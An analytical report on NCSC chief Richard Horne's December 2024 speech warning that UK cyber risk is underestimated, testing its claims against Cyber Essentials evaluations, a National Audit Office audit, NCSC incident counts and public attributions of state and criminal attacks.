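# Richard Horne's December 2024 speech on underestimated cyber risk in the UK

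## The speech and its argument that cyber risk is underestimated

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the UK government's technical authority on cyber security. The government created it in 2016 by merging teams from several organisations, including the security service MI5 and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and it is part of GCHQ. Its staff write security advice for everyone from power companies to parents, run certification schemes, and help victims of serious attacks. They can also use secret intelligence about who is attacking British networks.

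The NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024), its eighth, covers the twelve months to 31 August 2024. Richard Horne, the agency's new chief executive, launched it on 3 December 2024 with his first major speech. His statement that the severity of the cyber risk facing the UK "is being widely underestimated" made the headlines.

Horne had been in the job for about two months. According to UKAuthority's *Richard Horne to lead National Cyber Security Centre*, he came from PwC UK, where he chaired the cyber security practice. Before that he was managing director of cyber security at Barclays, which seconded him to the Cabinet Office to help write the government's first cyber security strategy. He holds a doctorate in mathematics and cryptography. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency NCSC announces Richard Horne as its next chief executive*, he was the first person with formal academic training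 in the field to run the agency.

### What Horne said, and what the press release left out

Horne (2024), in *NCSC CEO’s speech to mark the launch of the NCSC Annual Review*, began with the NCSC's founding mission, to make the UK the safest place to live and work online. He said the mission was the same but the challenge had grown. He described a "contest for cyberspace" between people who use technology to improve their lives and people who want to turn dependence on it into a weapon. The UK has one of the most advanced digital economies in the world, and its power, water and public services run on online systems, which makes those systems attractive targets. Horne cited the attacks on Synnovis, a pathology supplier to the NHS, and on the British Library as examples of what an attack can do.

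Horne said that hostile activity in UK cyberspace "has increased in frequency, sophistication and intensity". He spoke briefly about Russia and China, and at more length about a recent case in which, according to the US authorities, attackers affiliated with the Chinese state had broken into American telecoms networks. Because telecoms networks are connected across borders, the NCSC judged that there was "almost certainly" a threat to British data from "opportunistic collection", meaning that the attackers could take whatever data they could reach. Every sector was at risk of such theft, since information did not have to be very valuable to be worth taking.

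He did not say until this point that people underestimate the risk. A few sentences later, he said he had been struck most since taking the job by the "clearly widening gap" between the threat and the country's exposure to it on one side and its defences on the other.

The last third or so of the speech was about remedies. The NCSC had been publishing guidance since it began, but too few organisations were acting on it. Horne wanted them to treat security as an investment instead of a "necessary evil". He also wanted a technology market that rewards products with security built in, and he welcomed the new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He asked organisations to prepare to keep working through successful attacks and recover from them, a step he said people often overlook.

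Journalists had seen much of this in advance, in the NCSC's *Risk facing UK "widely underestimated", cyber chief to warn* (2024). Most sentences appear in both the release and the speech, but in a different order. The release puts the widening gap first, before any description of the threat. It also words the gap slightly differently ("the exposure and threat we face"), so it is possible to tell which text a reporter used. The Record's *UK cyber chief warns country is ‘widely underestimating’ risks from cyberattacks* has the release's wording and credits an advance preview. On Russian sabotage, the release mentions only the head of MI5, while Horne's speech also mentioned the Chief of SIS (MI6), the foreign intelligence service.

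The bigger difference is that the release includes Horne's general warnings about Russia and China but omits the telecoms case. That case was the most specific thing he said about British data, and the only claim in the speech for which he stated a degree of confidence. The release also adds the year's incident totals and a passage on artificial intelligence, both taken from the Review. The delivered speech has no incident figures and does not mention AI.

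### The argument in four steps

Horne was giving a speech, not a proof, and he announced his conclusion before the main reason for it. Put back in order, the reasoning goes something like this:

1. The UK depends more and more on digital technology.
2. Hostile activity against it is growing.
3. Defences have not kept pace, so the gap between threat and defence is widening.
4. Organisations do not see this, so they underestimate the risk.

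Before testing any of it, it is worth pulling apart the word "risk", which can cover three different things. *Threat* is what hostile people are able and willing to do. *Exposure* is how much of what the country relies on lies within their reach. *Expected harm* is what all this is likely to cost, and a rough formula for it is

expected harm = number of attempts × share that succeed × loss from each success

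A growing threat raises the number of attempted attacks and, if attackers become more skilful, the share that succeed. Growing exposure raises the loss from each successful attack. Defences lower the share that succeed, and good recovery plans lower the loss. The number of attempts, the success rate and the loss can therefore move in different directions. If attempts double while better defences cut the success rate by 60%, and the loss per successful attack stays the same, expected harm falls by a fifth even though the threat has grown a great deal.

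The gap Horne describes is between threat and exposure on one side and defences on the other. Neither side has a unit of measurement, so nobody can measure the gap directly, but outsiders can check threat, exposure and defences separately.

Horne gave no figure for the growing dependence on technology, but hardly anyone would dispute it, and there is plenty of public evidence for it.

The claim that hostile activity is growing is much harder to check. Horne's stated evidence was "the intelligence we can access through being part of GCHQ", which the public cannot see. Competent spies hide their break-ins, so an intelligence agency may well know about attacks that the victims have never noticed, and the lack of public evidence is not a reason to dismiss the claim. But accepting it means taking the word of the organisation that is asking for action.

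The public evidence is mixed. The NCSC's own count of incidents rose that year, but the share of businesses that had identified a breach or attack in the previous twelve months fell from 50% to 43%, according to the government's annual *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025). Interviewers collected those answers between August and December 2024, so they cover almost exactly the period Horne was talking about. A year later, the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reported the same figure of 43%.

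The survey suggests that the average business was not experiencing the increase Horne described. This doesn't refute him, because most of what the survey records is phishing, it leaves out sole traders and nearly all of the public sector, and it counts only attacks that somebody noticed and was willing to report. State espionage would barely appear in it.

The speech and the Review are also in some tension over how sophisticated attacks are. In the Review, the NCSC complained that the media are too quick to call breaches sophisticated, and wrote that the vast majority of attacks still use well-known techniques against well-understood weaknesses. Both accounts can be true if the best attackers are improving while most attacks stay crude, but they call for different responses. Basic precautions stop crude attacks, and the remedies in the speech rely heavily on such precautions.

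### Cyber Essentials as a test of the defences

Horne's main evidence about defences was that organisations were not following the NCSC's guidance. The most measurable part of that guidance is Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate introduced in 2014. To get one, an organisation completes a self-assessment, which an assessor checks, showing that it has five basic controls: firewalls, securely configured devices, limits on who can access what, protection against malware, and prompt security updates. A stricter version, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing.

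Take-up of Cyber Essentials is low. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the department commissioned from the research firm Pye Tait, reported 31,294 certified organisations in February 2024, or about one in 180 of the 5,656,010 organisations in the economy. Joseph Jarnecki, a research fellow at the defence think tank RUSI, said in The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* that with so few users it was hard to know whether the scheme was value for money.

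The 0.55% figure makes take-up look worse than it is, because about 95% of those 5.7 million organisations have fewer than ten staff, and many presumably consist of one person. Among private businesses with 250 or more staff, 30.8% had the certificate, compared with 0.2% of those with fewer than ten. The breaches survey excludes sole traders and businesses with no online presence, and its published estimates imply a population of about 1.4 million businesses. Take-up would be roughly 2% of that population.

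Organisations can also have the defences without the certificate. In DSIT's 2025/2026 survey, 5% of businesses said they held Cyber Essentials, while 24% said they had controls in all five areas. So the NCSC inferred too much when it wrote in the Review that it had issued only 30,000 certificates and that "millions of organisations" were therefore leaving themselves open to preventable attacks. Its conclusion may still be true, since 76% of businesses didn't report having controls in all five areas, and self-reports are probably generous. Of the 53 organisations in the evaluation that were certified to ISO 27001, a more demanding international standard, but not to Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five controls.

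The larger problem is that low take-up is evidence about the level of the defences, while Horne claimed that the gap between threat and defences was widening. The scheme was issuing about 500 certificates a month in January 2017 and more than 3,500 a month by February 2024, and the NCSC reported a 20% rise in the year the Review covers. If the gap is still widening, either the threat is growing faster than take-up or certificates are a poor measure of the defences, so the claim again depends on the secret intelligence.

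### The 92% figure

In the speech, Horne cited research from insurers, who had found that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls in place were 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim.

Feryal Clark, then cyber security minister, had relied on the same number six weeks earlier. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, Clark told an anniversary event for the scheme that the government had long believed the scheme improved security and could now "prove" it.

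The figure of 92% fewer claims is limited evidence. Anne W, the NCSC's head of industry assurance, explained in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* (2024) that it comes from the provider of the free insurance bundled with the certificate. That insurance pays out up to £25,000, and only organisations with a turnover under £20 million qualify. According to the evaluation, an earlier version of the statistic (80% fewer claims, on 2022 data) compared certified organisations with others that held the same policy without the certificate. That comparison is sensible, but it shows only a correlation. Horne, Clark and Anne W did not say how many claims the 92% was based on, or whether anyone had adjusted for the organisations' size or sector.

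Certified organisations may make fewer claims because they were already more careful, and the evaluation contains some evidence for this. Pye Tait asked current and former certificate holders to rate, from 1 to 10, how far they would have put each of the five controls in place if they had never been certified, and the average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2. DSIT acknowledged that these organisations may have been more security-minded to begin with, though it also suspected that they overrated themselves. Claims are also an imperfect measure of attacks, because some of the organisations interviewed already had better insurance elsewhere and would presumably claim on that instead.

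Some evidence points the other way. The most common main reason for getting certified, given by 35%, was that a government contract required it, and a firm that certifies because it has to isn't doing so out of caution. There is also decent evidence that the controls themselves work. The evaluation cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues, which found that the controls dealt with 99% of 200 vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit over the internet. When the same group looked at 20 small and medium-sized firms in 2019, the controls fully dealt with 69% of the 137 applicable vulnerabilities and partly dealt with another 29%.

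The certificate probably reduces successful attacks, but nobody knows by how much. Following organisations from before certification to a year or more afterwards would have helped to estimate the effect. The evaluators considered doing this, but chose a one-off comparison with uncertified organisations, partly because it was quicker.

### What the auditors found inside government

Eight weeks after the speech, the National Audit Office, the government's spending watchdog, published independent evidence on the government's cyber defences. *Government cyber resilience* (2025) examined GovAssure, a new scheme under which departments assess their most important IT systems and independent reviewers check the results. In its first year, from April 2023 to July 2024, 35 departments assessed 72 critical systems, and the reviewers checked 58 of them.

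The results showed that several fundamental controls were poorly developed across departments, including knowing what equipment they had, monitoring it for intruders, and planning how to respond to an attack. Departments also reported at least 228 "legacy" systems, old technology still in use, and had no fully funded plan to fix 120 of them. One in three cyber security posts in central government was either empty or filled by a temporary worker. The government had aimed to be "significantly hardened" against attack by 2025, but the auditors concluded that it had not improved fast enough to meet that aim.

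The audit strongly supports the claim that defences are weak, at least in central government, which is all it covers. Its support for a widening gap is weaker. Before April 2023 the government relied on departments' ratings of themselves and had no detailed, reliable data, so there is no earlier measurement to compare with. The auditors also added no independent evidence about the threat. They quoted the NCSC, including its sentence about the gap, so the "widening gap" in both documents is the same claim.

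In 2021 the government allocated departments £1.3 billion for cyber security and for fixing legacy systems. The auditors found that since January 2023 some departments had significantly cut back their security programmes to pay for other priorities. If the threat was growing at all during that time, the gap between the threat and those departments' defences very likely widened too.

### Do organisations underestimate the risk?

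The headline claim, that cyber risk is underestimated, has the least support. Horne said "we believe" and did not specify who was underestimating the risk. The NCSC was a little more specific in the Review, where it blamed "organisations from all sectors", but neither text contains any measure of what organisations think the risk is. Showing that someone underestimates a risk requires both their estimate and the true figure, and Horne supplied neither.

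The breaches survey offers partial evidence on whether cyber risk is underestimated. For the 2025/2026 edition, Ipsos interviewed a random sample of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities, mostly by telephone, between August and December 2025. Among businesses, 72% said their senior managers saw cyber security as a high priority, as did 100% of large businesses. But only 30% of businesses had carried out a risk assessment covering cyber security in the past year, 25% had a formal plan for responding to an incident, and 15% had looked at the risks from their immediate suppliers. Only 17% recognised the name Cyber Essentials when the interviewer read it out.

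This could mean that businesses say the right thing without meaning it, or that they mean it but can't afford to act on it. One small health and social care business told the interviewers that it couldn't find £18,000 for new computers. In that case the manager has estimated the risk correctly but spent the money on something else. The audit of central government points to a mixture of the two explanations. Some departmental leaders had not seen how cyber risk affected their goals, but departments were also moving money away from addressing it even after officials had told ministers that the risk was "extremely high".

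The best evidence for Horne's claim is probably in the Cyber Essentials evaluation. Pye Tait asked organisations to rate, from 1 to 10, how worried they were about falling victim to a successful attack in the next year. Current and former certificate holders averaged 5.8. Organisations that had never been certified averaged 3.7, even after weighting to match the certificate holders by size and region, and 72% of them used no other security standard either. If worry tracked danger, the organisations with less outside checking of their defences would have been more worried. Their lower scores are what you would expect if going through certification teaches people what can go wrong. The evaluators warned that the two groups might differ in unmeasured ways and that they had not drawn the certified group at random.

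A typical small business that doesn't worry much about cyber attacks may be judging its own risk reasonably. Among businesses in the 2025/2026 survey that had suffered a breach or attack, the median perceived cost of the most disruptive one was £0, and the 95th percentile was £4,000. However, DSIT cautioned that very expensive incidents are rare and that a survey of this size captures them poorly.

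Such a business leaves out the harm to everyone else. When criminals attacked Synnovis, much of the damage fell on patients whose hospitals depended on it. A supplier can judge its own expected losses correctly and still be far less protected than the country needs it to be. Adding up thousands of reasonable private estimates will then give a national figure that is too low. Horne's claim is most plausible if he meant the national figure. It is much less clear that the average business misjudges its own risk.

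## What the incident figures count and what they show

The incident totals in the Review and the press release count cases that reached the NCSC's Incident Management team. They are the most direct public evidence the agency has offered that hostile activity is growing, but how much they prove depends on how the agency counts a case.

### How the NCSC grades an incident

Since 2018 the NCSC and law enforcement have used one six-category scale for every kind of victim, from government departments to private individuals. The definitions below condense those in the NCSC's *Categorising UK cyber incidents*.

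| Category | Name | What qualifies | Who usually leads the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | National cyber emergency | Lasting disruption of essential services, or damage to national security, that leads to deaths or to severe economic or social harm | Ministers, through the emergency committee COBR |
| 2 | Highly significant | Serious impact on central government, essential services, much of the population or the economy | NCSC |
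| 3 | Significant | Serious impact on a large organisation or local government, or considerable risk to central government or essential services | NCSC |
| 4 | Substantial | Serious impact on a medium-sized organisation, or considerable risk to a large one or to local government | NCSC or law enforcement |
| 5 | Moderate | An attack on a small organisation, considerable risk to a medium-sized one, or early signs of activity against a large one or the government | Law enforcement |
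| 6 | Localised | An attack on an individual, or early signs of activity against a small or medium-sized organisation | Local police |

The NCSC calls incidents in categories 1 to 3 nationally significant. These categories lie above a "national impact threshold", according to Infosecurity Magazine's article on the scale's launch, *NCSC: New Categorization Framework Will Improve Cyber-Response*.

The grade reflects how much an incident matters to the country, which can differ greatly from how much it hurts the victim. An attack that puts a small firm out of business is category 5. An intrusion into a government department that has done no damage yet can be category 3, because a considerable risk to central government is enough.

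Only the NCSC and law enforcement decide what counts as a considerable risk, and that decision takes judgement. The Scottish Government's *Public sector cyber incident co-ordination procedure* lists the category names but omits the full descriptions, on the grounds that the organisation under attack is not responsible for grading. The Review names only a few of the year's nationally significant incidents, such as the one at the British Library, so outsiders cannot check how the team graded the rest.

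### From 1,957 reports to 12 incidents

Reports, which the Review's chart calls "tips", are notices of possible attacks that nobody has yet sorted by seriousness. The Incident Management team assesses how severe each case is and what it could do to the UK. If the team decides that a case needs its support, the case becomes a handled incident. Victims who ask for help won't necessarily get it. In a leaflet for victims, the NCSC promises only that it "may be able to provide advice and support", and says it gives priority to networks of national significance.

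In the year to August 2024, the NCSC received 1,957 reports and handled 430 of them (22%) as incidents. It classed 89 of the 430 as nationally significant and placed 12 of those "at the top end of the scale".

Compared with the year before, reports fell by 2%, from 2,005, while handled incidents rose by 16%, from 371. The increases were larger for more serious incidents. Nationally significant incidents rose by 44%, from 62, and those at the top end of the severity scale tripled, from four. Nationally significant incidents grew from 16.7% of the handled total to 20.7%.

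You would expect that pattern if attacks were becoming more serious, but also if the team had become a little readier to take cases on and grade them highly.

The 12 incidents at the "top end of the scale" were almost certainly category 2. The Review's own chart labels the 89 incidents that include them as "highly significant and significant", the official names of categories 2 and 3, so none of the 89 was category 1. The phrase "top end of the scale" can be misread as meaning category 1 emergencies, and some coverage described the 12 as critical or of maximum severity.

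The following year's Review supports this reading. Advania, an IT services company, summarised the Review's four yearly counts of "highly significant" incidents as 1, 4, 12 and 18. Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week* places the 18 at the second-highest level. The 12 incidents from the year before were serious, but the count does not mean the government had 12 national cyber emergencies.

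### How much the 2024 rise proves

The drop of 48 reports is weak evidence about how often attacks happen, because the total also depends on how the NCSC collects the data. In a note on the chart, the NCSC attributes the jump from 1,226 reports in 2021/22 to 2,005 in 2022/23 to a change in collection, and warns against comparing the 2,005 with earlier years. On its face, the later drop counts against the claim that attacks have become more frequent. The NCSC did not mention it in the text of the Review, where it compared most of the other totals with the previous year's.

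The tripling could also be due to chance. The NCSC recorded 16 incidents at the top end over the two years. If the underlying rate had not changed, each would have been equally likely to fall in either year, and the probability of at least 12 falling in the second would be about 4%. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but it can't be ruled out. The calculation also favours the NCSC's case because it treats incidents as independent. One newly discovered software flaw can cause several at once, which makes large swings more common. The run of 1, 4, 12 and 18 incidents over four years is better evidence of a real rise than the tripling.

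The NCSC also finds some incidents itself. In the year to August 2024 it sent organisations 542 individual notifications of incidents affecting them, up from 258. If those warnings led more victims to come forward, the number of handled incidents could have risen without any increase in attacks. The warnings could also have reduced that number, because almost half concerned activity that typically comes before ransomware, when the victim still has a chance to remove the intruder.

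The NCSC's figures can be checked against those of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, to which organisations also report incidents. Martin (2026) writes in *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator* that experts regard the ICO's data as the best available yardstick, though it too covers only what victims discover and report. The ICO recorded 1,253 ransomware incidents in 2023 and 752 in 2024, a fall of 40%. Over a similar period, the NCSC's ransomware reports rose by 7%, from 297 to 317.

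The two bodies may be counting different things. Criminals increasingly threaten to publish stolen data without locking the victim's files, and it is unclear whether the ICO's ransomware category includes such cases. Still, someone looking only at the ICO's ransomware figures would not have guessed that 2024 was a bad year.

### Stolen data, and how little the Review says about causes

The Review and the press release describe the figure of 347 differently. The Review says the NCSC received 347 reports of activity involving data theft or extortion over stolen data, while the press release presents the 347 as incidents the NCSC handled. Data theft or extortion therefore featured in 18% of reports received by the Review's description, or 81% of incidents handled by the press release's.

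The Review is probably right. It is the fuller document, and it shows that 317 reports of ransomware led to only 20 incidents that the team handled. It would be strange if nearly every report of data theft had led to one.

Of those 20 ransomware cases, 13 (65%) were nationally significant. That is about three times the rate for all handled incidents, so the ransomware cases the NCSC takes on tend to be serious. But those 13 make up only 15% of the 89 nationally significant incidents. The NCSC traced another six to two "zero-days", flaws that attackers exploit before the manufacturer has a fix. One was in Cisco's network equipment and the other in Palo Alto Networks' firewalls.

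That leaves 70 of the 89 with no published cause, or more if any of those six was also a ransomware case. The NCSC did not say how many were carried out by states and how many by criminals, although Horne warned about both. The split matters because the two call for different defences, and because a rise in espionage would mean something different from a rise in extortion. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, Horne later said the NCSC believed about 75% of attacks on infrastructure in the year to May 2026 were linked to states.

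New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre published more detail for the first quarter of 2026. It gave a count for each category, from three highly significant incidents down to 985 minor ones. Of the 77 incidents it picked out for specialist support, it linked 17% to states and 52% to criminals, and said it lacked the evidence to decide on the other 31%. A British breakdown would presumably also leave a large share unattributed, but it would still be more informative than a single total.

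### The later figures

The 2024 rise is small compared with the figures for the next two years. The table combines the 2024 Review's chart with 2024/25 totals from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents* and 2025/26 totals from Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (The Next Web, 2026). Each year runs from September to August.

| Year | Reports | Handled incidents | Nationally significant | Share of handled |
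|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021/22 | 1,226 | 355 | 62 | 17% |
| 2022/23 | 2,005 | 371 | 62 | 17% |
| 2023/24 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 | 21% |
| 2024/25 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 | 48% |
| 2025/26 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 | 24% |

In 2024/25 the number of nationally significant incidents more than doubled, rising by 115. Less serious incidents fell by 116, so the total number handled fell by one. The rise in nationally significant incidents is too large to be due to chance.

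One possible explanation is that serious attacks surged and the team could manage only about 430 cases a year, so it turned away less serious ones. The year's high-profile attacks on British retailers are consistent with this. Another is that the NCSC began to grade similar cases as more serious, which would raise the number of serious incidents without changing the total.

The NCSC does not appear to have said which it was, but it did give some causes. According to CPO Magazine's *“Nationally Significant” Cyber Incidents Are Now a Weekly Occurrence*, three software flaws accounted for 29 of the handled incidents. Even if all 29 were nationally significant, they would account for only about a quarter of the increase.

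Highly significant incidents (category 2) rose by six, from 12 to 18, while category 3 incidents rose by 109, from 77 to 186. Category 3 leaves more room for a change in judgement, because a considerable risk to government or essential services is enough, while category 2 on paper requires a serious impact. The distinction may be looser in practice, since Security on Screen describes the 18 as having had "the potential" for a serious impact. These figures don't prove that the grading changed, but almost all of the increase was in the category where such a change would be easiest to miss.

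At the launch of the 2025 Review in October, Horne said that "over half" of the incidents the NCSC handled were nationally significant. That slightly overstated the share, which was 47.6%. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the Review gave 48%, but the firm explained "nationally significant" using wording from the definition of category 1. That would make all 204 nationally significant incidents national emergencies.

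A year later the number had dropped by 61% to 80, below the 2023/24 total, while reports had risen by 6%. The NCSC does not appear to have explained this fall either, and it is hard to reconcile with what Horne said during the year. In April 2026, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026), he said the NCSC was handling four nationally significant incidents a week and that the rate had been fairly steady since October. Four a week over those six months is about 104, well over the 80 that the NCSC later reported for the full year.

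The April figure may have been an average over the previous year, which would have included some of the much busier months before September 2025, or the NCSC may have regraded some incidents before it published the total. Without an explanation, the 204 and the 80 are not safe to compare, and the smaller rise from 62 to 89 is also harder to trust.

If the rise to 89 supports Horne's warning, then the fall to 80 is evidence against it. Horne did not take the fall as good news. When he launched the 2026 Review that November, he warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). His argument was about how quickly attackers can now find old flaws and did not depend on the year's totals.

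By then, the ICO's figures were moving in the opposite direction from the NCSC's. Organisations reported 1,371 cyber incidents to the regulator between July and September 2026, more than in any previous quarter, although ransomware reports kept falling. The ICO put most of the 1,371 in a catch-all category, so outsiders cannot tell what kind of attack drove the increase. The NCSC's year includes only July and August of that quarter, so a surge that began in late summer would mostly appear in the next Review.

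## Russia, China, criminals and AI in the threat picture

The NCSC did not say how many of 2024's serious incidents came from states, so the public has to judge the threat from what Horne and the Review said about each group of attackers. It helps to separate three kinds of claim about foreign states. *Naming* a state as a threat means saying it has capable hackers and is willing to use them. *Attribution* means saying who carried out a particular attack. Judging *intent* means saying what the attackers wanted. Investigators might be sure which group broke into a water company without knowing whether it wanted customer records or a way to stop the pumps.

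British intelligence analysts use a standard scale for how probable they think such a claim is. "Almost certain" means roughly 95% or more, "highly likely" about 80% to 90%, and "likely" about 55% to 75%. The phrases don't describe the evidence or how bad the outcome would be. You could test the scale by checking whether at least 19 out of 20 "almost certain" judgements turn out to be right, but few attributions are ever publicly confirmed or refuted. Outsiders can still look closely at which part of a sentence the phrase covers.

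### Russia

Horne relied mostly on other people's warnings about Russia. Pat McFadden, then Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, had spoken a week earlier about the "aggression and recklessness" of Russian cyber activity. He told a NATO conference in London that a Russian cyber attack could turn off the lights for millions of people. Horne added that cyber attacks were becoming more important to Russian actors, alongside physical sabotage, which the heads of MI5 and MI6 had both discussed in public. Today in the Markets reported that MI5 had warned in October that Russian spies wanted to cause "mayhem" on British streets.

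Horne named Russia as a threat but did not attribute any particular attack to it, although he had material to draw on. In September 2024, according to Silicon UK's *UK Underestimates Threat Of Cyber-Attacks, Says NCSC Head*, the NCSC and nine international allies had described espionage campaigns by a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

The NCSC was more specific in the Review, writing that Russia had "routinely" used wiper malware, which deletes data, against Ukraine's government and infrastructure. Wipers are unusually good evidence of intent to do damage, because they bring in no ransom and collect no secrets. But Russia was using them against a country it had invaded. For NATO countries, the NCSC claimed only that Russia was routinely trying to break into their systems, as a spy would also do, and to influence opinion about Ukraine.

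The Review also covers activist hackers, or "hacktivists", such as the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn. These groups traditionally flood websites with traffic until they stop working. The NCSC had seen a "stark increase" in their interest in infrastructure and cited a US advisory on the threat to American water facilities. It said Russia was "inspiring" such groups without having "formal or overt" control over them, which made them less predictable. It still held the Russian state responsible for what they did.

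That last claim is a political judgement about blame, and technical evidence can't settle it. It also has a drawback, because if Moscow doesn't control a group, the group's attacks are weak evidence of what Moscow intends. The words "formal or overt" don't rule out hidden control, which would make the attacks much better evidence, but the NCSC didn't claim there was any.

Better evidence for the sabotage warning came a year later. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that the UK and EU member states blamed the FSB, Russia's security service, for a December 2025 attack on the energy grid of Poland, a NATO member. If the attack had succeeded, 500,000 people could have lost electricity. The choice of target makes espionage an unlikely motive.

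### China

Horne called China "a highly sophisticated cyber actor" with a growing ambition to project its influence abroad. He then relayed the US authorities' attribution of the break-ins at American telecoms companies, but did not say whether the NCSC had independently reached the same conclusion.

The NCSC itself judged only that a threat to British data "almost certainly" existed. Horne did not say that the attackers had taken any.

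Horne did not explain why even low-value information was worth stealing. The NCSC's Review gave a possible reason, which is that AI would almost certainly help attackers extract more intelligence from stolen data. When sorting through data takes little effort, it makes sense to steal even data that will probably be useless. According to the Review, the attackers in the US had been after customers' call records, which are tedious for people to sift in bulk.

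The Review's British cases are firmer. In March 2024 the government accused hackers affiliated with the Chinese state of two operations against democratic institutions. The NCSC assessed that a group called APT31 was almost certainly responsible for online reconnaissance of parliamentarians' emails in 2021, and that a different group had almost certainly compromised computer systems at the Electoral Commission between 2021 and 2022. In both cases, "almost certainly" refers to who was responsible. Reconnaissance does not necessarily involve breaking into an account, and the NCSC did not report in the Review that APT31 had done so.

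The government made these accusations roughly two to three years after the events, so the lack of public attributions for attacks in 2024 was very weak evidence that states had not carried out any.

Intent is hardest to judge in the case of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American infrastructure, including energy, transport and water. The NCSC co-signed an advisory about it in February 2024. In the Review, the agency wrote that this activity "could be laying the groundwork" for destructive attacks, and in the same sentence called it "a clear warning about China's intent". Later in the Review, it stated without hedging that Chinese actors are "prepositioning" on infrastructure, meaning that they are gaining access now so they can cause disruption later.

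A water company has few secrets that would interest a foreign spy, so hidden access to its network is probably meant for sabotage. But a government can prepare for sabotage without having decided to carry it out. The evidence that China wants the option of disrupting infrastructure in a crisis is stronger than the evidence that it will do so.

China, Russia and Iran have each denied earlier British accusations of malicious cyber activity, according to Reuters (2026). The denials are weak evidence of innocence, because a guilty government would issue them too. But when the accuser keeps its evidence secret, the public has to choose which government to believe.

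### The damage Horne described came from criminals

Both of Horne's examples of harm were ransomware attacks. One hit the British Library in October 2023 and compromised most of its online systems. The NCSC used it in the Review to illustrate that criminals exploit weaknesses whatever the victim's size or sector.

The June 2024 attack on Synnovis did more harm to the public, disrupting thousands of procedures and appointments across six NHS trusts. Later that month the NCSC was investigating reports that sensitive data had appeared online. The NCSC described the attack as financially motivated.

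Horne did not say that criminals were responsible for either case. Just before he mentioned them, he spoke of "hostile states and malicious actors" who were "seeking to cause maximum disruption and destruction". That is a poor description of a ransomware gang, which uses disruption to pressure victims into paying. A listener who knew nothing else about the two cases could easily have mistaken them for sabotage by a foreign state.

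Horne also warned against complacency about the "severity" of state threats and the "volume" of criminal ones. The contrast doesn't fit his examples, since the severe incidents he described were criminal. It doesn't fit the Review well either, where the NCSC called ransomware "the most immediate and disruptive threat" to critical national infrastructure and noted that ransom payments worldwide had passed $1 billion in 2023.

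Most of the publicly known harm from states consisted of stolen information and footholds that might matter in a future conflict. Such harm could be enormous or never happen, and counting this year's disrupted hospital appointments doesn't help estimate it. Horne may well have been right to put the threat from states first, but almost all the public evidence of severe damage in the UK concerned attacks by criminals.

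State and criminal threats also overlap. According to the Review, most ransomware criminals work from countries that refuse to act against them. British police therefore have to use indirect methods. In 2024 the National Crime Agency and its foreign partners took over the infrastructure of LockBit, then the leading ransomware group, and named its main operator. In October the UK sanctioned 16 members of the Russian gang Evil Corp.

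Iran and North Korea, which further blur the line between states and criminals, appear in the Review and the press release, but Horne did not mention them in the speech. The NCSC said North Korea's hackers work partly to raise money and evade sanctions, mainly by targeting cryptocurrency. It also judged that British firms were "almost certainly" being targeted by North Korean IT workers who pose as freelancers from other countries and send their earnings home. A company that hires one of these workers could be funding a hostile state through its payroll without being hacked.

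According to the Review, Iran's hackers succeed with fairly simple techniques such as spear-phishing, which uses deceptive messages written for a particular victim. They also target industrial control systems, the computers that run physical machinery. In August 2024, US agencies warned of ransomware attacks by Iran-based hackers on schools, hospitals and other organisations. The NCSC thought much of Iran's activity that year had probably focused on the Israel-Hamas war, but judged Iran was willing to target the UK.

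### Three-quarters of infrastructure incidents

Horne gave a figure for the state threat in his Annual Security Lecture at RUSI on 17 June 2026. He said the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and the organisations that support it, and that it believed about 75% had links to states.

News reports disagree about when the 200 incidents affecting UK infrastructure took place. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) puts them all between January and May 2026. But Newswav quotes Horne as saying "Between June last year and this May", which is twelve months. RUSI, which hosted the lecture, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK Critical Infrastructure, NCSC Warns* (2026) also give the period as June 2025 to May 2026. The five-month version is wrong, and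 it raises the monthly rate from about 17 incidents to about 40. Computer Weekly's headline also attributes all 200 to states, but the 75% reported by Infosecurity Magazine would be about 150.

The lecture seems to contradict the 2024 Review, which called ransomware the most immediate threat to infrastructure, but both can be true. States may account for most of the incidents while criminals cause most of the disruption, because spies try to stay hidden and ransomware gangs have to announce themselves to get paid. The balance may also have shifted towards states between 2024 and 2026.

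The 75% also depends on what the NCSC looks for. A ransomware victim usually knows it has been attacked, while a state intrusion may be discovered only because an intelligence agency searched for it. If the NCSC searched harder, the share linked to states would rise even if state activity had not changed.

Many of the 200 incidents were probably not very serious. The NCSC graded only 80 incidents of any kind as nationally significant in the year to August 2026, which overlaps with the lecture's period by nine months. Unless the summer of 2025 was extraordinarily busy, a large share of the 200 fell below that level.

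Horne argued that adversaries were prepositioning throughout British infrastructure. According to The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026), he cited Volt Typhoon as the clearest example, so the best public case was still the American one from the 2024 Review. He also said the NCSC was regularly stopping breaches "before their intent becomes clear". This helps the victims, but it means the agency often has to infer an intruder's plans from the intruder's choice of target.

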